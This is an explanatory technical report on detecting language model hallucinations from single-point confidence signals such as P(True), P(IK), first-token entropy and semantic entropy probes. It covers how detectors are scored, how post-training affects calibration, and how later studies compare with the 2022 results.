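# Detecting language model hallucinations from final-token confidence: P(True), P(IK), semantic entropy probes and their limits

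## Where a model's confidence can be read, and how a detector is scored

A language model can answer a question fluently whether or not it has learned the right answer. Hallucination detection tries to identify which individual answers are probably false. One family of methods reads the model's own confidence at a single point in the text, in one pass and without sampling further answers. The best-known versions come from two papers. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic asked models whether their own answers were true, and also trained models to predict which questions they would answer correctly. In *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024), Kossen, Han and colleagues at Oxford trained small classifiers on a model's internal state. These methods are sometimes loosely called "final-token probabilities", although several of them don't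 read any output probability.

### From text to next-token probabilities

A model processes text as tokens, which are common words and fragments of rarer ones. The University of Washington's *Tokenization* slides describe byte-pair encoding, a standard way to build the list of tokens. It starts from single characters and repeatedly joins the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens in a body of text into a new token, until the list reaches a chosen size.

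Each token enters the model as a vector, a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then transforms that vector, and the result at a given layer and token position is called the hidden state. Models usually have 12 to 96 layers or more (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025, *Speech and Language Processing*). Each layer computes a token's hidden state from that token and the ones before it, never from later ones, so the hidden state at the end of a question does not depend on the particular answer that follows.

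After the last layer, the language modeling head turns the hidden state into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities for the next token, so the probabilities for the first token of an answer come from the last position of the prompt.

The model can then pick the most probable token each time (greedy decoding) or draw one at random according to the probabilities (sampling). Temperature controls how adventurous the sampling is. With logits $u_i$ and temperature $T$, the probability of token $i$ is

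$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/T}}.$$

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in a later draft of the same textbook, show how temperature changes the probabilities for a vocabulary of four words with logits 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5. The top word gets a probability of 0.44 at temperature 1, 0.59 at 0.5 and 0.95 at 0.1, which is close to greedy decoding. At temperature 10 the four words are nearly equally likely, and the top one gets 0.27.

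A token probability is hard to interpret without knowing the temperature used to compute it. Anyone with the logits can convert the probability from one temperature to another at a single position after a fixed text. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this conversion fails over a whole answer, because drawing a different token at any step changes every later distribution. Reading confidence this way also requires access to the logits, which many commercial models do not expose.

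### What the detectors are asked to detect

Definitions of hallucination vary. The word first meant content "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source", mostly in summaries. Kossen and colleagues use it for output that sounds plausible but is false and arbitrary. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) treats hallucinations as plausible falsehoods, a special case of the errors a model makes. In its example, an open model asked for Kalai's birthday gave three different wrong dates in three attempts, although the prompt asked for a date only if the model knew it. The paper also repeats a common distinction between extrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the training data or the outside world, and intrinsic ones, which contradict the prompt, such as a wrong count of the letter D in "DEEPSEEK".

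*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) uses a broader definition that includes unsupported statements as well as false ones. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) uses the broadest, counting every kind of model error as a hallucination, and cites a survey that found 31 distinct frameworks for the concept.

This report uses "hallucination" to mean a plausible but false output. The experiments mostly test the narrower question of whether a short answer to a factual question is wrong. In *The First Token Knows*, Gabriel and Wang (2026) explicitly define "hallucination detection" as predicting correctness when a model answers short factual questions from memory, "following common benchmark practice".

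The labels depend on how a study decides whether an answer is right. On TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, Kadavath and colleagues compared strings, while Gabriel and Wang used a second language model as judge. Both methods will mislabel some answers. The labels also record only whether an answer is right, although the definition used by Kossen and colleagues includes the word "arbitrary". If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, that answer is not arbitrary, but a detector that rated it safe is still scored as having missed an error.

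### Four places to take a reading

Our example is the question "Who was the first president of the United States?" and the answer "George Washington", where we assume for simplicity that each word is one token.

| Position | In the example | What the method reads | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token of the question | the question mark | hidden state | P(IK); semantic entropy probes, first variant |
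| First content token of the answer | "George" | probabilities of the candidates for this token | first-token confidence |
| Last token of the answer | "Washington" | hidden state | semantic entropy probes, second variant; correctness probes |
| Token after a follow-up question about truth | "(A)", which stands for True | probability of this token | P(True) |

P(IK), short for "probability that I know", is the estimated probability that the model will answer a question correctly, computed before it generates an answer. To estimate it, Kadavath and colleagues added a small output component to the model, separate from the language modeling head, and read its score at the last token of the input. If the prompt ends with a cue such as "Answer:", they read the score at the last token of the cue.

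First-token confidence uses the model's ordinary output probabilities at the point where the answer begins. Gabriel and Wang skip spaces, punctuation and stock openings such as "Answer:" to find that point. They take the 100 most probable tokens there, rescale their probabilities to sum to 1, and compute the entropy $H$, which measures how spread out the probability is. The confidence is $1 - H/\log 100$, which equals 1 if a single token has all the probability and 0 if all 100 are equally probable. If the answer starts right after the prompt, this distribution comes from the same position where P(IK) is read, so the two methods can use the same hidden state in different ways.

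A probe is a small classifier trained on hidden states. A linear probe, the usual kind, multiplies each number in the hidden state by a learned weight, adds up the results, and converts the sum into a probability. The training labels determine what that probability means. A correctness probe learns from labels that mark the model's answers as right or wrong. A semantic entropy probe learns to predict whether the model's answers would vary in meaning if several were sampled. Kossen and colleagues tested semantic entropy probes at the last token of the input and at the last token of the answer, just before the marker that ends the output.

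P(True) requires another prompt, which contains the question and the proposed answer, followed by the options "(A) True" and "(B) False" and the words "The proposed answer is:". The score is the probability that the model gives to "(A)" as the next token.

Of these methods, only first-token confidence and P(True) use next-token probabilities, and only P(True) takes them at the end of the full sequence. "Single-point signal" is therefore a more accurate name for the whole group than "final-token confidence".

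### Why not use the probability of the whole answer?

A model already assigns a probability to every answer it could write, calculated by multiplying the probabilities of the answer's tokens, each given the tokens before it. Other measures of confidence are still useful because this probability belongs to a particular string of words, and users care about what the words mean.

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, illustrate the problem with the capital of France. Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The most likely string has a probability of only 0.5, but the two strings that mean Paris total 0.9. If "It's Paris" is replaced with "Rome", the entropy is still 0.94, although the model is now unsure of the answer. Adding up the probabilities of strings with the same meaning before computing the entropy lowers it to 0.33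 in the "It's Paris" case and leaves it at 0.94 in the "Rome" case.

Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, had described the same effect in multiple-choice tests, where "computer" loses probability to "PC" even though only one of them is on the list of options. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that this competition cannot change which option wins if the total probability of all strings outside the list is smaller than the gap between the top two options. Even then, the winning option's probability can be far too low as a measure of confidence.

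An answer's probability also falls as the answer gets longer, even if the model is equally confident in every token. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give an answer a probability of about 0.35, and twenty give it about 0.12. The common fix is to average the log-probabilities over the tokens. Kuhn and colleagues note that this has little theoretical justification, and that longer answers sometimes really are more uncertain. Kadavath and colleagues also averaged rather than summed when they tested this kind of score, because harder programming problems tend to need longer solutions and a sum would mix up difficulty with length.

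P(True) avoids most of this because the final choice is between two fixed labels, each a single token, however the answer is worded. First-token confidence can still be affected by wording. If a model's probability is split between opening with "Paris" and opening with "It's", the first-token distribution looks uncertain even when both openings lead to the same answer, and Gabriel and Wang's skipping rule does not cover an opening like "It's". Their questions call for short answers, which should keep the problem small there, but it would presumably grow with more conversational replies.

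### Scoring a detector

Suppose a detector gives four answers confidences of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and the answers are right, wrong, right and wrong.

The most common score in this literature is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Suppose two right answers have confidences of 0.9 and 0.6, and two wrong answers have confidences of 0.8 and 0.3. The right answer has the higher confidence in three of the four possible pairs of one right and one wrong answer, all except 0.6 and 0.8, so the AUROC is 0.75.

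The Brier score is the average squared distance between confidence and outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0:

$$\tfrac{1}{4}\left(0.1^2 + 0.8^2 + 0.4^2 + 0.3^2\right) = 0.225.$$

Lower scores are better. A detector that gives every answer 0.5 scores 0.25, and this one does only slightly better, mostly because it gave 0.8 to a wrong answer.

A model is calibrated when its stated probabilities match how often it is right, so about 70% of the answers it gives a 70% probability should be correct. Kadavath and colleagues measure this with the expected calibration error. They sort the predictions by confidence into ten bins of equal size, take the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each bin, and average the ten gaps. In a toy example with four answers and two bins, the upper bin has an average confidence of 0.85 and the lower one 0.45, and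 half the answers in each are right. The gaps are 0.35 and 0.05, so the error is 0.20.

Now halve every confidence.

| | AUROC | Brier score | Calibration error, two bins | Calibration error, four bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original confidences | 0.75 | 0.225 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Halved confidences | 0.75 | 0.244 | 0.175 | 0.45 |

Halving the confidences does not change the AUROC, because the answers stay in the same order. The Brier score gets worse. The calibration error improves with two bins and worsens with four, which mainly shows that it is unreliable on small samples.

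A detector can be well calibrated but rank answers poorly, or the reverse. Giving 0.5 to all four answers would be perfectly calibrated, since half of them are right, but useless for telling them apart. Good ranking with poor calibration also occurs in practice. Kadavath and colleagues found that models trained further with human feedback looked badly calibrated, and that a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed this on three evaluations. When there are only two labels, as in P(True), changing the temperature cannot reorder the answers, so it can improve calibration without changing the AUROC.

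A good ranking of answers by confidence is enough to choose the least certain tenth for human review. A user who wants to release only answers with a 90% chance of being right needs calibrated scores, or a labelled sample of their own questions on which to set the cut-off. Gabriel and Wang recommend setting thresholds separately for each domain.

A Brier score can look good just because the outcomes are easy to predict. If a model gets 5 questions in 100 right, a constant confidence of 0.05 gives a Brier score of about 0.05, which looks excellent even though a constant can't separate right answers from wrong ones. Kadavath and colleagues warn of this for small models on hard mathematics and programming tasks. The AUROC of such a constant confidence is 0.5, which is chance level.

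### How much the position matters

Orgad and colleagues trained correctness probes at different positions in the same answers, which they let the models write at whatever length they liked. Besides the usual places they tried the "exact answer token", meaning the part of the reply whose alteration would change whether it is correct. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", that is "Hartford". On TriviaQA they measured these AUROCs:

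| Position of the probe | Mistral-7b-Instruct | Llama 3-8b-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| End of the question | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Last token of the reply | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Exact answer token | 0.85 | 0.83 |

Reading at the exact answer token works best for both models, by a wide margin for Mistral and a slim one for Llama. The other two positions rank in opposite orders for the two models, so there seems to be no general rule on whether to read before or after the reply. The end of the question does surprisingly well, given that the hidden state there is computed before the model generates the answer. A reading there can reflect how likely the model is to get the question right, but it must give the same score to a right and a wrong answer sampled from the same prompt.

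*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) argues against reading confidence from a fixed position, because nobody knows in advance which token carries the signal. It adds that probes built for the last token also confidently label words such as "the" and "of" as true or false, before the sentence has made any claim. This objection matters most for long replies. In a one-word answer, the last token and the exact answer token are the same or nearly so, and much of the evidence for single-point signals comes from answers of about that length. In longer replies, the exact answer token is the better position to probe, but it must first be located, which Orgad and colleagues did with a language model. P(True) doesn't need this step, because its prompt puts the complete answer before a fixed position where confidence is read.

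## Asking the model whether its own answer is true

P(True) grew out of a result about multiple-choice questions. Kadavath and colleagues worked with four Anthropic language models of 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. Nearly all their experiments used pretrained models, also called base models, which had only learned to predict the next token, on 850 billion tokens of text, about a tenth of it code. The chat assistants that most people use go through further training, which greatly affects how far the 2022 results apply to them.

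### Calibration on multiple-choice questions

The prompt labelled each possible answer with a letter and asked for only the letter, so the probability the model gave a letter served as its confidence in that option. In this format the largest models were well calibrated on BIG-Bench, a large collection of varied tasks, and on MMLU, a set of exam questions from many academic subjects. They were well calibrated even on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, and on LogiQA, a set of logic problems that the models found hard. Calibration almost always improved with model size, and it also improved when the prompt contained five solved examples ("five-shot") instead of none ("zero-shot").

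Calibration was worse with BIG-Bench's default format, which lists the options without letters and has the model write out its choice, than with lettered options. With letters, the model sees all the options before choosing and each option is a single token, so its probability isn't spread across different phrasings of the same answer. Across the BIG-Bench tasks, there was no visible correlation between a model's accuracy and its calibration.

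A model can do well on such a test just by comparing the options with each other, without judging whether the best one is correct. To check this, Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option of each question with "none of the above". This makes some questions ambiguous, though they judged that it works for the vast majority of MMLU. Accuracy on MMLU fell sharply, and calibration on the replaced option became much worse. Even the 52-billion-parameter model chose "none of the above" too rarely, and giving it 20 solved examples did not fix this.

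Newer models still have this weakness. In *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (2025), fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) raised accuracy on questions where "none of the above" was correct, but only to 57.7%. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) suggests that the difficulty depends on how tempting the wrong options are. When every listed option was wrong and came from unrelated questions, the models picked "none of the above" in 93% to 100% of cases. With the wrong options that belonged to each question, they picked it in 79% to 88% of cases on HotpotQA, a set of questions about encyclopedia articles. On lists drawn from European Court of Human Rights cases, they picked it in only 7% to 37%. When "none of the above" was not offered, every available choice was wrong, but the models' average confidence in their choices was still 0.74 to 0.87 on the legal lists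 and on a set of tool-selection questions.

A model that chooses "none of the above" too rarely may still give it more probability when the other options are bad. *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler, 2026) used that probability only as a warning signal. Each model sampled four answers to a question and was then given them as a list with "none of the above" at the end. It had to choose one of its own answers, but the more probability it gave to "none of the above", the lower the confidence score. In 12 comparisons on the largest and smallest models tested, adding this option raised the AUROC 11 times. The method needs several sampled answers, so it isn't a single-point signal.

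### The P(True) procedure

To avoid the problem with "none of the above", Kadavath and colleagues dropped the list of options and asked the model about one answer at a time. They first tried this on answers the model had not written. For each BIG-Bench question, they asked separately whether the correct answer and one random wrong answer were true. The 52-billion-parameter model was well calibrated here too, except at very high and very low probabilities, where it was overconfident.

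To measure P(True), Kadavath and colleagues sampled one answer from the model at temperature 1, put it into the True/False prompt described earlier, and ran the model once on that prompt to get the probability of "(A)".

Later studies usually rescale the probabilities of "(A)" and "(B)" so that they sum to 1. If $u_A$ and $u_B$ are the logits of the two labels and $T$ is the temperature, the score is then

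$$P(\text{True}) = \frac{p_A}{p_A + p_B} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u_A - u_B)/T}}.$$

Rescaling can make a large difference, because a model may put much of its probability on tokens that are neither label. *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) tested a method similar to P(True), in which the model is asked whether the answer is correct and the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" are compared. On TriviaQA, rescaling raised the AUROC of Gemma 3 4B from 0.520 to 0.775 but made almost no difference for GLM-4 9B (0.749 and 0.748).

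Kadavath and colleagues also tried a variant in which the prompt includes five of the model's own sampled answers, and the model then evaluates one of them. In their example, the question asks for the third president of the United States, the samples include Thomas Jefferson twice and James Monroe once, and the model must classify "James Monroe" as true or false. The repeated "Thomas Jefferson" is useful evidence that Monroe is wrong. This variant requires generating four extra answers, so it is no longer a one-pass method and is closer to repeated sampling, with the model itself evaluating the samples. The paper's headline results come from this variant, with 20 solved examples in the prompt.

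### What the 2022 experiments found

Three of the five main tasks require short answers: TriviaQA, arithmetic, and Lambada, where the model supplies a missing word in a passage. The other two require longer answers. In GSM8K, the model solves school-level word problems in written steps, and in HumanEval, it writes short Python programs.

Without examples from the task at hand, the 52-billion-parameter model's P(True) scores clearly separated right answers from wrong ones but were badly calibrated. Scores were typically close to 50%, and on arithmetic almost every answer, right or wrong, scored above 50%. Even this "zero-shot" prompt contained six hand-written examples. It was the first prompt the team tried, and they did not tune it. Adding 20 examples from the task improved the calibration much more than the AUROC.

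Showing the model five samples improved performance a lot on the three short-answer tasks and less on GSM8K and HumanEval, probably because matching short answers are easy to spot, while two correct programs can look quite different. The combination of five samples and 20 examples had the best Brier score on every task. On GSM8K and HumanEval, however, the fixed prompt was better than the 20 examples at picking out a subset of accurate answers.

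The paper measured this last ability by keeping only the answers with P(True) above 0.5. Accuracy among them was much higher than among all answers, and the gap widened as models grew. Kadavath and colleagues took this as a sign that checking improves faster than answering. The result is encouraging, but accuracy after filtering doesn't show how many right answers the filter removed.

They also had models of each size judge answers from models of every other size. Larger models were better judges, and answers from smaller models were easier to judge, whichever model did the judging. So for P(True), improving a model makes it a better judge but also makes its own errors harder to detect. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that a model's own samples may lie close to its boundary between valid and invalid answers. A base model also has no explicit way of telling its own earlier text from someone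 else's.

### Simpler baselines: token loss and entropy

An appendix to the same paper tests whether measures that take less compute or are more direct can separate questions the model can answer from those it can't. The one that takes the least compute averages the loss, or negative log-probability, over the tokens of the model's greedy answer. This average had some power to separate the two groups. On HumanEval, the model did poorly on every problem where it was high.

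A second baseline tested the idea that hallucinations are diverse: a model that knows an answer should keep repeating it, and one that doesn't should produce something different each time. Kadavath and colleagues sampled 200 answers to each question and estimated the entropy of the answer distribution,

$$H(A \mid Q) = \mathbb{E}_{A}\Big[-\sum_i \log P(a_i \mid Q, a_1, \dots, a_{i-1})\Big],$$

where $Q$ is the question, $A$ is a sampled answer and $a_i$ are its tokens. On TriviaQA, entropy was lower on average for questions that the model got right.

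On HumanEval, entropy became less informative as models grew. The larger models solved harder problems, but often with many different correct programs, so high entropy no longer meant that the model was unable to solve the problem. A third baseline, the model's average loss on a single text containing 30 sampled answers in sequence, also became less informative as models grew. Kadavath and colleagues concluded that this kind of entropy is not a robust measure of whether a model knows the answer.

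For trivia, grouping answers by meaning fixes this, as in Kuhn and colleagues' Paris example. Grouping programs would be much harder because it would require working out which of them behave alike.

### What post-training does to the probabilities

Post-training is any training that follows pretraining. One common form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), adjusts the model to produce answers that people rate highly. Kadavath and colleagues examined RLHF only in a quick experiment, in which a temperature of 2.5 largely repaired calibration on three evaluations. They warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might harm calibration in ways that changing the temperature could not fix.

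In *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024) tested 14 chat models on five multiple-choice datasets. They measured confidence as the probability of the chosen letter, as in the 2022 multiple-choice tests, without a follow-up question. Most models were clearly overconfident, and the more accurate ones were no better calibrated (the correlation between accuracy and calibration error was −0.21, not significantly different from zero). But the more accurate models were better at giving correct answers higher probabilities than wrong ones. AUROC, which measures this, had a correlation of 0.83 with accuracy and rose from 0.52 for Falcon 7B to 0.86 for GPT-4 Turbo. Twenty labelled questions were enough to set a useful threshold for abstaining. At least up to 2024, then, post-training had distorted the probabilities, but they could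 still help predict which answers were correct.

Xie and colleagues explain the distortion by comparing what pretraining and reward training optimize. Suppose a model judges many similar answers, 70% of which are correct, and outputs "Yes" with probability $p$ for each. Pretraining minimizes the log loss, $-0.7\log p - 0.3\log(1-p)$, which is lowest at the calibrated value, $p = 0.7$. If training instead gives one point for each correct "Yes" or "No", the expected reward is $0.7p + 0.3(1-p) = 0.3 + 0.4p$, which is highest at $p = 1$. Reward training of this kind therefore pushes the model towards certainty even when the evidence is only moderately good.

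They tested the idea by training Qwen3-4B-Instruct further on the same data in three ways: supervised fine-tuning, which uses the pretraining loss on example answers; GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm; and DPO (direct preference optimization), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. The TriviaQA columns below show the "Yes"/"No" self-evaluation. The averages cover seven tasks, four of which use the probability of the answer label itself.

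| Further training | AUROC, TriviaQA | Calibration error, TriviaQA | AUROC, average | Calibration error, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.829 | 0.255 | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.908 | 0.050 | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| GRPO | 0.869 | 0.191 | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 0.851 | 0.172 | 0.785 | 0.117 |

Supervised fine-tuning clearly gave the best results. The table gives less support to the paper's other claim, that GRPO and DPO made confidence less reliable. Calibration error fell under both, which Xie and colleagues attribute to higher accuracy, and only DPO lowered the average AUROC. The starting model had already been through GRPO, so its confidence may already have been too unreliable to get much worse. The training data covered the same seven tasks and their self-evaluation questions, so the gain from supervised fine-tuning may not carry over to unfamiliar tasks.

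Overconfidence matters in practice when a system looks up sources whenever the model's confidence falls below a threshold. With the original model, moving the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 raised the share of TriviaQA questions sent for lookup only from 25% to 31%, because nearly all the confidence scores were close to 0 or 1. After supervised fine-tuning, the same change raised the share from 1.6% to 83.5%.

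Other researchers have tried changing the reward used in training. Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, usually learn from a reward that depends only on whether the final answer is correct. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) found that training with this reward substantially worsened calibration on new kinds of task, and that adding a reward for calibration improved it. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue that accuracy and calibration pull the model's parameters in conflicting directions if training simply adds the two goals together. Their method separates them, and on mathematics and coding tasks it matched the accuracy of GRPO with better calibration than the alternatives they tried.

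### Is a temperature adjustment still enough?

Adjusting the temperature often corrects calibration for single-token decisions, but the best value is not always 2.5. *Safety-Flag* (2026) tested language models as content moderators and found that the best temperature ranged from 2.7 for OLMo to 9.0 for Llama. Fitting one temperature per model cut the calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6. If the logit of "True" is 5 higher than that of "False", P(True) is 0.99 at temperature 1, 0.88 at 2.5 and 0.64 at 9.

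Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) are much more pessimistic in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*. They compared up to 20 base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models on science and mathematics questions. Many of the instruction-tuned models, though not Mistral's, put nearly all their probability on a single answer letter, whatever the question. Among the reasoning models, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral settled on one option early in their reasoning and also put nearly all their probability on it, while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 kept weighing several options, and their probabilities stayed spread out and fairly well calibrated. Müller and colleagues suspect that differences in training explain this, but the developers have not published enough detail to check.

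The same study applied P(True) to long worked answers, whose average length ranged from under 300 tokens on the easiest dataset to about 2,400 on the hardest. Many models gave almost every answer a score near 1, and the scores had no meaningful relation to correctness. Müller and colleagues argue that temperature scaling cannot fix such scores, because they no longer contain information about correctness.

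That is right if the scores are constant. But scores of 0.999 and 0.9999 look identical on a calibration plot and can still rank two answers correctly, and a higher temperature would widen the gap between them. Müller and colleagues did not use AUROC as an evaluation criterion, so their conclusion is mainly about calibration. Xie and colleagues found sharply polarized scores together with AUROCs of about 0.8. The safest reading is that fixed thresholds are useless when scores cluster near 1, and that whether the scores still rank answers correctly has to be measured for each model and task.

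### P(True) on newer models

Several studies from 2026 measured that ranking directly, and their results are all over the place.

Besides the "none of the above" test, Kapikiran and colleagues ran plain P(True) on models from Ministral 3B up to GPT-4.1. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, Phalod (2026) compared P(True) with the likelihood of the chosen option on multiple-choice questions. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) tested three models on questions about tables. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash to state the probability as a number in their reply, because they treated both models as closed systems whose token probabilities were unavailable.

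| Study | Model | Questions | AUROC of P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kapikiran and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | TruthfulQA; MMLU; medical exams | 0.71; 0.62; 0.64 |
| Kapikiran and colleagues | Ministral 3B | the same | 0.57; 0.67; 0.65 |
| Phalod | Qwen2.5-7B | ARC-Challenge (school science); TruthfulQA | 0.89; 0.67 |
| Phalod | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | TruthfulQA | 0.49 |
| Phalod | TinyLlama-1.1B | TruthfulQA | 0.36 |
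| *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* | three models | tables | 0.51 to 0.61 |
| Meyer and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 5; DeepSeek Flash | TriviaQA | 0.96; 0.92 (stated in text) |

The highest figures deserve the least weight because they come from Meyer and colleagues, who used 99 questions on which the two models made only eight and nine errors, so a few answers could change the AUROC substantially. When they reworded the confidence question and kept the answers fixed, 4% to 9% of the answers crossed a threshold of 0.8. Phalod found a similar sensitivity to wording in Qwen2.5-1.5B on TruthfulQA, where the AUROC was 0.55 with one wording and 0.62 with another.

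Whether asking the model is worth the extra step depends on the alternative. For Qwen2.5-7B on ARC-Challenge, P(True) scored 0.89, against 0.56 for the option's length-averaged likelihood. On TruthfulQA, P(True) did worse than the length-averaged likelihood for TinyLlama and the distilled DeepSeek model, and the summed likelihood was often stronger. On table questions, Gemini's P(True) was at chance (0.51), while the confidence the model wrote out reached 0.81.

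The results differ most from those of 2022 on model size. Kadavath and colleagues found that self-evaluation improved as models grew, whereas Kapikiran and colleagues found no such trend. GPT-4.1 was nearly twice as accurate as Ministral 3B, yet its P(True) ranked answers worse on two of three datasets. But the four models of 2022 shared a design and a training recipe, while the newer ones come from different developers and differ in post-training as well as size. The trend may also be missing because a stronger model's remaining errors are probably the ones that look most plausible to it.

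### Semantic calibration

All these scores come from the probability of one token. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) ask whether a model's free-form answers are calibrated, ignoring differences in wording. They sample 50 answers to a question at temperature 1 and group those that mean the same. The model's semantic confidence is the share of answers in the largest group. In a semantically calibrated model, among questions where that share is 70%, the most common answer is right 70% of the time.

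Pretraining does not directly optimize for semantic calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues explain how it could still arise by considering a miscalibrated model that is right only 60% of the time when its top answer has 70% of the probability. Shifting some probability away from the top answer in all such cases would lower the training loss. If that shift is easy to learn, pretraining should already have made it. They prove that a model is perfectly semantically calibrated exactly when no such shift would lower its loss. The claim that pretraining already makes the shifts that are easy to learn is partly conjecture.

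The model has to start shifting probability at the first token of its answer, which it can only do if it can already predict how its answers will be distributed over meanings. Base models should therefore be semantically calibrated when they answer directly, but models trained on rewards or preferences need not be, because they no longer minimize the same loss. Calibration may also fail when a model reasons step by step, since it usually can't predict which answer its reasoning will lead to.

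More than 650 experiments, with models from 0.5 billion to about 70 billion parameters, supported this fairly well. Nearly all base models were well calibrated on trivia and mathematics when they answered in a word or a sentence. Many post-trained models were miscalibrated, and typically overconfident. In a comparison of three related versions of Mistral 7B, the base model and the supervised fine-tuned model were better calibrated than the version also trained with DPO, which fits Xie and colleagues' argument about training losses. Step-by-step reasoning made base models underconfident on mathematics. On GSM8K, the most common answer was almost always right, even when it made up a fairly small share of the samples.

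Size made no difference for base models, unlike in the multiple-choice results of 2022. One possible reason is that lettered options also test whether a model can handle the format, which may be harder for small models than answering the question.

Müller and colleagues found that agreement among ten sampled answers stayed well calibrated for instruction-tuned and reasoning models, even after long chains of reasoning. This seems to conflict with the second and third predictions. The difference may be partly due to how the studies measured calibration. Müller and colleagues used the correlation between confidence and accuracy across bins, which can be high even when a model is overconfident throughout. Nakkiran and colleagues measured the size of the gap between confidence and accuracy. Neither study shows whether models stay calibrated on misconceptions that are common in the training text.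 Nakkiran and colleagues expect such misconceptions to cause miscalibration on TruthfulQA, but did not test this.

Measuring semantic confidence takes dozens of samples, so it cannot replace a single reading. The proposed mechanism is still relevant to single readings because it requires that the model can predict the spread of its own answers from the question alone. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this on GSM8K by training small add-on modules for Qwen2.5 base models to predict that spread. The underlying model was well calibrated where the modules came close to the true distribution, and tended to be poorly calibrated where they did not, as with step-by-step reasoning.

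## Predicting from the question alone whether the model knows

If a model can predict how much its answers will vary before writing one, it may also be able to predict how often they will be right. P(IK) is this second prediction. It needs only the question, so a system can use it to decide whether to abstain, look up a source or pass the question to a stronger model before generating anything.

### Training the predictor

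Kadavath and colleagues considered two designs. In one, the model answers the question "With what confidence could you answer this question?" with a percentage. In the other, a value head, a small extra output component, turns the hidden state at the last token into a probability that the model knows the answer. They hoped solved examples would help the verbal design on new tasks, but early experiments showed no major gains, so they used the value head.

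To make the training labels, they sampled 30 answers to each question at temperature 1 and marked each one right or wrong. Every sample became a separate training example, made up of the question and the label "I know" or "I don't know". A question with 20 right answers and 10 wrong ones therefore appears 20 times with the first label and 10 times with the second. If the head gives this question a probability $p$, its average log loss is

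$$-\tfrac{20}{30}\log p-\tfrac{10}{30}\log(1-p),$$

which is lowest at $p = 2/3$. None of the labels is 0.67, but together they push the head towards it.

The head starts out untrained, so a few examples in the prompt are not enough. Kadavath and colleagues fine-tuned the whole model along with the head, computing the loss only at the last token of the input. Because individual labels are noisy, they used large batches of 7,680 examples, which covered all the labels for 256 questions.

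Generating one greedy answer and using its correctness as the label takes less compute, but the label can be misleading. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.3 and spreads the other 0.7 thinly over many wrong ones. The greedy answer is right, so the label is "I know", although seven in ten sampled answers would be wrong. *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (Miftakhova and Zaytsev, 2026) compared this label with the share of wrong answers among ten samples, using probes that read only the prompt. On five models with up to 9 billion parameters, training on the share of wrong answers matched or beat training on the greedy label. On SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, the AUROC rose from 0.852 to 0.857 for the model that gained least and from 0.732 to 0.780 for the one that gained most.

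Despite its name, P(IK) estimates a success rate, which is not quite the same as knowledge. Owain Evans gave the example of asking a model to name a composite integer from 1 to 100. There are 74 of them, so a model that picks numbers at random will be right about three-quarters of the time and will seem to know the answer fairly well. The score still works as a warning about errors, since 0.74 is the chance of a right answer, but it can mislead someone who treats a high score as evidence that the model has learned a fact.

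### From trivia to other tasks

Kadavath and colleagues trained one version of the 52-billion-parameter model on TriviaQA alone and another on TriviaQA, arithmetic, Lambada and Python functions from GitHub, which the model had to complete so that they passed tests. Neither version was trained on GSM8K. For the scores below, a question counts as known if more than half of the sampled answers are right.

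| Test questions | AUROC, trained on TriviaQA | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier score, trained on TriviaQA | Brier score, trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |
| Lambada | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |

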